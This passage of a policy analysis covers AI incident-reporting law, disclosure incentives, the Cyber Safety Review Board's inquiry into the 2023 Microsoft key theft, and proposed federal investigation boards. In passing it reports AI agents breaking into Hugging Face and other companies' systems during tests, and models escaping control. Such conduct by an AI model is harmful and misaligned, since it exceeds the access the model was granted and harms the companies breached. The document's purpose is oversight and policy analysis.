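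This describes the Hugging Face incident well and would be a much better trigger for a report than an injury. But the statement as quoted calls for monitoring, not wider reporting, and better monitoring alone would not have made OpenAI tell anyone outside the company about the message board its staff saw in May.

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed an order in September asking two state agencies for recommendations by 16 November. The recommendations were to include ways to expand reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents" such as the summer's hacks, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*.

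On 10 November the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a long guide to putting SB 53 into practice. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write that California needs to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and must decide how to sort the reports. They see SB 53 as a way to collect evidence for future policy, because acting too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave people exposed. A company whose stolen key still works cannot wait a year for that kind of evidence the way a legislator can. One of the guide's writers has since joined Anthropic, and another has joined the Californian office that receives the reports.

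Two days later, the White House's AI task force discussed national standards for how developers report safety incidents. No national standard appears to have followed by early December.

On 18 November, a panel of four experts recommended that California shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents from 15 days to 48 hours and expand the incidents that developers must report to government agencies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. The panel also proposed extending whistleblower protections to contractors and former employees. This might help staff at a testing firm who discover that a client's model has reached the internet, depending on how lawmakers define a contractor.

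The state would also gain the power to order a model's immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Neither account of the recommendations mentions requiring a developer to warn other developers, or requiring the state to warn them on its behalf.

Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly to put "full incident reporting" into law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return to Sacramento on 7 December.

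### Reasons to widen the duty

Voluntary disclosure has already proved too slow, a problem that a wider law could fix. In July, KQED warned that silence from Google, Meta and several other developers did not mean their models had stayed under control. It was right about Google, which did not confirm its incidents until September. If California had required a report within 48 hours of discovering any unauthorised entry into another company's systems, the state would have known about Google's cases by about the start of August.

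An authority that received several such reports could also notice when they involved the same supplier. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI would all have named Irregular in their reports, provided the form had a field for suppliers. This would matter most when a supplier doubts what its customers report, as Okta did.

The maximum fines in California and New York are too small to make reporting the cheaper choice for a company that considers only its own costs. In Alder's example, a confidential report became cheaper than silence once the penalty for concealment passed about $4.7 million. With California's maximum fine of $1 million for failing to report, silence would cost an average of 0.3 × $21 million = $6.3 million, against $7.4 million for a report. New York's maximum of $3 million would raise the average cost of silence only to $6.9 million. The European maximum is far above the threshold,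 since 3 percent of a $10 billion turnover is $300 million. A company caught breaking the law would also lose some trust, so even a small fine may have more effect than this calculation shows.

### Overload, security and conflicting rules

California required makers of self-driving cars to report when their systems disengaged during road tests. The California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* says this led to "overreporting of routine, non-safety deactivations" and supports replacing the requirement with one that focuses on events that matter for safety.

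A badly drafted AI rule could produce far more reports. If a rule had covered every incident in the Axios count, California would have received tens of thousands of reports in 2026. A rule limited to confirmed entry into someone else's systems would have produced a handful from each developer, few enough for an official to read them all and call the companies at risk. But the narrower rule would miss early signs such as OpenAI's message board.

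Incident reports could help an intruder. SB 53 includes a finding that they may contain information that could threaten public safety if it got out. The risk is small now because the form requires little detail. A form useful to Birch would require network addresses, suppliers and unrepaired flaws, which would make a collection of reports worth stealing. The law requires the emergency office to restrict access to reports about the internal use of models, but sets no such rule for reports of stolen weights. California would need to add one before requiring more detail.

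Confidentiality under the state laws also doesn't stop prosecutors from using the reports. California's attorney general enforces SB 53 and may handle incident reports, and New York's office must consider sending them to the state's attorney general. Neither law has CIRCIA's ban on using a report as evidence in court. In the week of Newsom's recommendations, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over cyberattacks by its agents. After that, a developer's lawyers will probably advise it to file the shortest report the law allows. A wider reporting duty would work better if lawmakers combined it with a safe harbour for the report and left victims free to sue over the breach.

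Conflicting state rules are a smaller problem so far. California and New York use nearly the same definitions, so a developer could write one report within 72 hours and send it to both. If California widens its definition and cuts its deadline to 48 hours, developers will have to report some incidents in California but not in New York. Illinois has a similar law, and although another short form takes little work, developers may reasonably worry that three offices will interpret the same facts differently. Companies also don't know how long the state laws will last, because the White House has issued an executive order that seeks to limit their effect through lawsuits and cuts to federal funding.

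California and New York may each let developers comply by meeting an equivalent federal reporting rule instead. A developer that did so would have to send New York a copy of each federal report when filing it, while California could accept the federal filing without a copy. Newsom's *SB 53 Signing Message* said that businesses should not face duplicate or conflicting requirements if Congress adopted standards at least as strong.

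## Public investigation boards and the 2023 Microsoft cloud breach

California and New York keep developers' incident reports confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether the reports are accurate. A public inquiry lets them check. The fullest example is a US government board's investigation of a breach at Microsoft, which rents cloud computers to both OpenAI and Anthropic. In 2023, intruders linked to the Chinese government used a stolen Microsoft key to read other organisations' email, and the board spent about seven months investigating.

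### What the stolen key allowed

When somebody logs in to a cloud email service, the login system issues a token signed with a secret number called a signing key. The mail server then checks the signature instead of asking for the password again. Anyone who holds the signing key can make a token for any user, whereas the Drift intruder had to steal a separate token for each customer.

The stolen key dated from 2016, and Microsoft meant it only for personal accounts, such as Hotmail. Businesses and governments had a separate login system with its own keys. At customers' request, Microsoft published a single list of valid keys for both systems, but it did not adequately update the software that had to tell the two kinds of key apart. Business mail servers therefore accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online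 Intrusion* (2024) concluded that the key and the flaw together could give access to essentially any mailbox in Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. The key could also have given access to other applications that relied on Microsoft for logins, though Microsoft is confident that the intruders used it only for email.

Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. Its staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and they stopped doing so that year after a major outage linked to the process. Microsoft had no automatic alert for old keys that still worked.

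### How the State Department noticed

The US State Department's security team saw odd activity in its mail systems on 15 June 2023. The next day, an alert the team had written, nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi", went off several times. The alert checked whether the programs reading each mailbox were the ones that normally did. It had produced false alarms before, and this activity could have been normal too, but the team investigated and contacted Microsoft that day, a Friday. By Monday the team knew that intruders had read six accounts, including those of staff preparing the Secretary of State's trip to Beijing. They took about 60,000 emails from the department in all.

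The alert depended on a log that Microsoft supplied only to customers who paid for a premium licence. Few, if any, of the other victims had bought that licence, and the Board heard that few organisations studied the log closely anyway.

Microsoft at first assumed that the intruders had stolen passwords or broken into the department's devices, much as Okta suspected 1Password's machines that autumn. On Microsoft's early advice, British officials spent two days collecting victims' devices, but the devices were irrelevant. On 26 June Microsoft discovered that the intruders' tokens were signed with its own key.

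After Microsoft revoked the key, any token signed with it had to be a forgery. Microsoft could search its records for that signature, and it identified 22 organisations and 503 related personal accounts, most of which only Microsoft could have found. The victims included the US Commerce Secretary, the ambassador to China and Congressman Don Bacon.

Notifying the victims was harder. Microsoft warned the Commerce Department on 23 June and dated the theft to 21 June, but logs later showed that the intruders had first got in on 6 June. The department could not check for itself because it had not paid for the premium log, and Microsoft could switch the log on only for future activity. Bacon received an email advising him to change his password and thought it might be fraudulent. Other victims mistook Microsoft's messages for spam and ignored them, so the FBI decided to contact every account owner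 it could identify. Microsoft gave the FBI the American victims' details on 10 July, more than three weeks after the State Department's call. The delay was partly due to legal limits on sharing the details without the victims' consent.

Microsoft also put off contacting CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, until it was more certain of the facts. CISA was already working at the State Department and approached Microsoft on its own initiative.

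### The Board's inquiry

The US government set up the Cyber Safety Review Board in February 2022, following an executive order from President Biden, to study major cyber incidents and recommend improvements. The Homeland Security Secretary announced the Board's third review, of the Microsoft case, in August 2023. The Board questioned 20 organisations, including Microsoft, the two government departments, British and Canadian officials, and the rival cloud providers Google, Amazon and Oracle.

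Evidence from Microsoft's competitors let the Board judge the company against their practices. Google recorded its tokens in a database wherever it could, so a forged token would match no record. Amazon gave each customer's users their own keys, whereas Microsoft had used one key to sign tokens for all its consumer accounts. The Board listed eight such protections and found that at least one major provider already used each. The State Department could not have made this comparison from its own logs, and Microsoft's rivals would have had little reason to explain their designs to Microsoft.

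The Board found that the breach was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate and requires an overhaul". Its seven reasons included Microsoft's failure to detect the theft of the key without a customer's help, and an infected laptop at a company Microsoft had bought. The same intruders had used that laptop to enter Microsoft's network in 2021. Microsoft suspected the 2021 intrusion was connected to the theft but had no direct evidence. It had considered 46 explanations for the theft, but neither Microsoft nor the Board could establish which was right.

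In a public post on 6 September 2023, Microsoft wrote that the intruders had probably found the key in a crash dump, a copy of a computer's memory saved when a program fails. It soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key and admitted this to the Board in November, but it left the post uncorrected and told the Board that the errors were "not material". When the Board asked in writing whether it would correct the post, Microsoft replied that describing its deliberations would reveal privileged legal advice. It published a correction on 12 March 2024, eight days before the date on the Board's report.

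The Board objected that customers needed to know the cause was still unknown, because whatever had allowed the key to leak might not have been fixed. Okta took forty days to correct its list of victims in 2023, and Anthropic withdrew part of its account of the test breaches within two months, both voluntarily. Microsoft took more than six months to issue its correction, and did so only after repeated questions from people who had seen its evidence.

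In *CSRB Report on Microsoft* (Shostack + Friends Blog), the security engineer Adam Shostack called the report a "well-earned rebuke" and thought the Board had given Microsoft the benefit of the doubt.

### What changed afterwards

The inquiry influenced the correction more than any other change. By the time the Board reported, Microsoft had also stopped reserving detailed security logs for customers who paid extra. The Board wanted every cloud provider to supply logs of access to business data at no extra charge and keep them for at least six months. With such logs, the Commerce Department could have looked back to 6 June and found the first intrusion itself.

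Microsoft announced a company-wide security programme, the Secure Future Initiative, in November 2023, while the inquiry was under way. Rob Joyce, who sat on the Board for the National Security Agency, wrote in *Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024) that he had seen significant effort by Microsoft to replace outdated technology and improve basic security. It is hard to say how much of this Microsoft would have done without an inquiry, since embarrassment over the breach might have prompted it anyway. The programme also came too late to prevent another intrusion, which Microsoft disclosed in January 2024, by hackers whom the US government links to Russian intelligence.

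The Board recommended that cloud providers tell the government about suspected state-backed intrusions even if no law requires it, say early on what they do not know, and promptly correct mistakes. It also wanted providers and the government to put victims in touch with one another so that they could investigate together. The Board could not order any company to follow these recommendations.

### The Board's limits and its dismissal

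The Cyber Safety Review Board could not compel anyone to give evidence. It praised Microsoft's full cooperation, but when Microsoft claimed legal privilege, the Board could only ask again. A company that had more to hide, or that depended less on government customers, might have refused to take part.

The Board's membership also created possible conflicts of interest. Twelve members took part in the Microsoft review, eight from government and four from outside. One of the four worked for the telecoms company Verizon, and the Board's next inquiry concerned Chinese intruders in telecoms networks. Government members had possible conflicts too, because the FBI, CISA and the National Security Agency each had an official on the Board and also gave evidence about their own response. But excluding everyone with a connection to a large cloud or security company would have left few people qualified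 to review such a company.

Representative Andrew Garbarino, a New York Republican, wanted the Board to be more open about how it chose its members and cases. In a March 2025 letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Rep. Garbarino Wants More Transparent Cyber Safety Review Board*, he worried that its structure had "inhibited the Board's ability to fulfill its mandate". The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairman Garbarino Urges Trump Administration to Examine Cyber Safety Review Board’s Efficacy* (2025) says that the government set up the Board after the SolarWinds intrusion, yet none of its three completed reviews was about SolarWinds.

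By then the Board had no members. On 20 January 2025, the first day of President Trump's second term, the Department of Homeland Security dismissed everyone on its advisory committees. The acting secretary cited a commitment to "eliminating the misuse of resources", according to The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB*. The Board was still investigating Salt Typhoon, a group of hackers that had breached at least nine telecoms companies. Axios' *Board firings, loyalty tests thin out U.S. government's cyber bench* (2025) reported that the order also removed all members of the department's AI Safety and Security Board.

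A senior official said the following month that the department would reinstate the Board "at the right time". Four Democratic senators asked again for its reinstatement in May, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Push to Revive Cyber Safety Review Board*. The department does not appear to have reinstated it.

### The July 2026 letter and two bills

The United States therefore had no working board of this kind when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. On 30 July 2026, a coalition of AI policy and research groups asked the Trump administration to open an independent investigation. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation and Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI led the letter, and signatories included people from the Future of Life Institute and Public Citizen. The signatories called the breach a clear warning and wanted the government to work with independent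 auditors to establish how it happened and whether existing safeguards and reporting arrangements were adequate.

MeriTalk reported that the White House had not answered. In September, AI companies were still largely investigating such breaches themselves, according to SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks*.

That month Senator Ed Markey, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed an independent board with the power to subpoena evidence. On 18 November Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act, which would set up a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA. For the two proposals, the table draws on Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents* and ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*.

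| | Cyber Safety Review Board | ROOT CAUSE Act | Markey's bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Executive order | Act of Congress | Act of Congress |
| Home | Homeland Security, with CISA managing and funding it | CISA | Independent body |
| Members | Officials and outside experts | Chosen under rules on membership and conflicts of interest | Five, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms |
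| Evidence | Voluntary | Rules on access to information; press accounts mention no subpoena | Subpoena |
| Enforcement power | None | None | None, as a non-regulatory body |

The ROOT CAUSE Act would require a majority vote of the new board to open a case, using published criteria. This would answer part of the complaint from Garbarino, who now chairs the committee that announced the bill. But members could also vote against opening an awkward case. An Act of Congress would make the new board more secure than its predecessor, which lost all its members through a single memo, but how much more would depend on who could dismiss the new members.

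Accounts of the liability rule differ. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the board's reviews would not assign civil or criminal liability, whereas ExecutiveGov reports that nobody would face liability based on its findings. The difference would matter to a breached company because, if the board merely avoided declaring anyone liable, a customer's lawyers could still try to use its account of an ignored alert in court. CIRCIA, the federal reporting law, explicitly bans using a company's report as evidence.

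The bill has little time to pass before the current session of Congress ends, when it would expire. CyberScoop notes that Democrats will then take control of Congress. Because the bill has a sponsor from each party, it would be fairly easy to reintroduce.

### Public blame and private candour

A public inquiry makes it harder for a company to hide facts. In Alder's example with a $30 million penalty for concealment, a hidden breach costs the company $50 million if it comes out. The chance of that is 30 percent, so silence costs an average of $15 million, compared with $20 million for publishing. If investigators raised the chance to 50 percent, the average cost of silence would rise to $25 million, more than the cost of publishing. But a board can investigate only the incidents it has heard of, so it would put the most pressure on a company that, like Microsoft, had admitted a breach but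 got part of the story wrong.

The Board's inquiry may make the next company less frank. Microsoft told the Board that its own public explanation of the breach was inaccurate, and the Board then cited the company's failure to correct it as one reason for condemning its culture. A lawyer who has read the Board's report might well advise a client to volunteer less. Subpoena power would make the Board less dependent on voluntary cooperation, but subpoenas do not generally override legal privilege.

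Confidential reporting encourages candour by avoiding blame, but it can also leave customers misinformed. If Microsoft had admitted its mistake to a body like NASA's aviation reporting system, that body would have had to keep the company's name secret while customers went on believing the crash-dump story. The Board could not have replaced a quick private warning either, because it published its findings nine months after the State Department's alert, far too late to help anyone whose mailbox was still exposed.

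Aviation uses both methods. NASA keeps reports of near misses confidential but passes accident reports to public investigators. AI developers could divide reports similarly, using protected channels for near misses and first warnings, and public inquiries for serious breaches that affect other companies.

The power to subpoena developers would need to be kept separate from a voluntary system for reporting near misses. Markey's bill would give both to the same board. A developer might hesitate to report a near miss, even anonymously, to a board that could later subpoena its records. Putting a board inside CISA raises a similar problem, because CISA will receive companies' confidential reports under CIRCIA. Investigators could avoid this problem by collecting their own evidence instead of using those reports.

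The breaches during Irregular's tests called for both private warnings and a public investigation. Irregular's warnings reached the other developers within days, faster than a public inquiry would have. But Irregular and its critics still disagree about whether this was one incident or several, and nobody has published a full list of the companies whose systems the models entered. An investigator with access to the records of Irregular and all four developers could settle both points.
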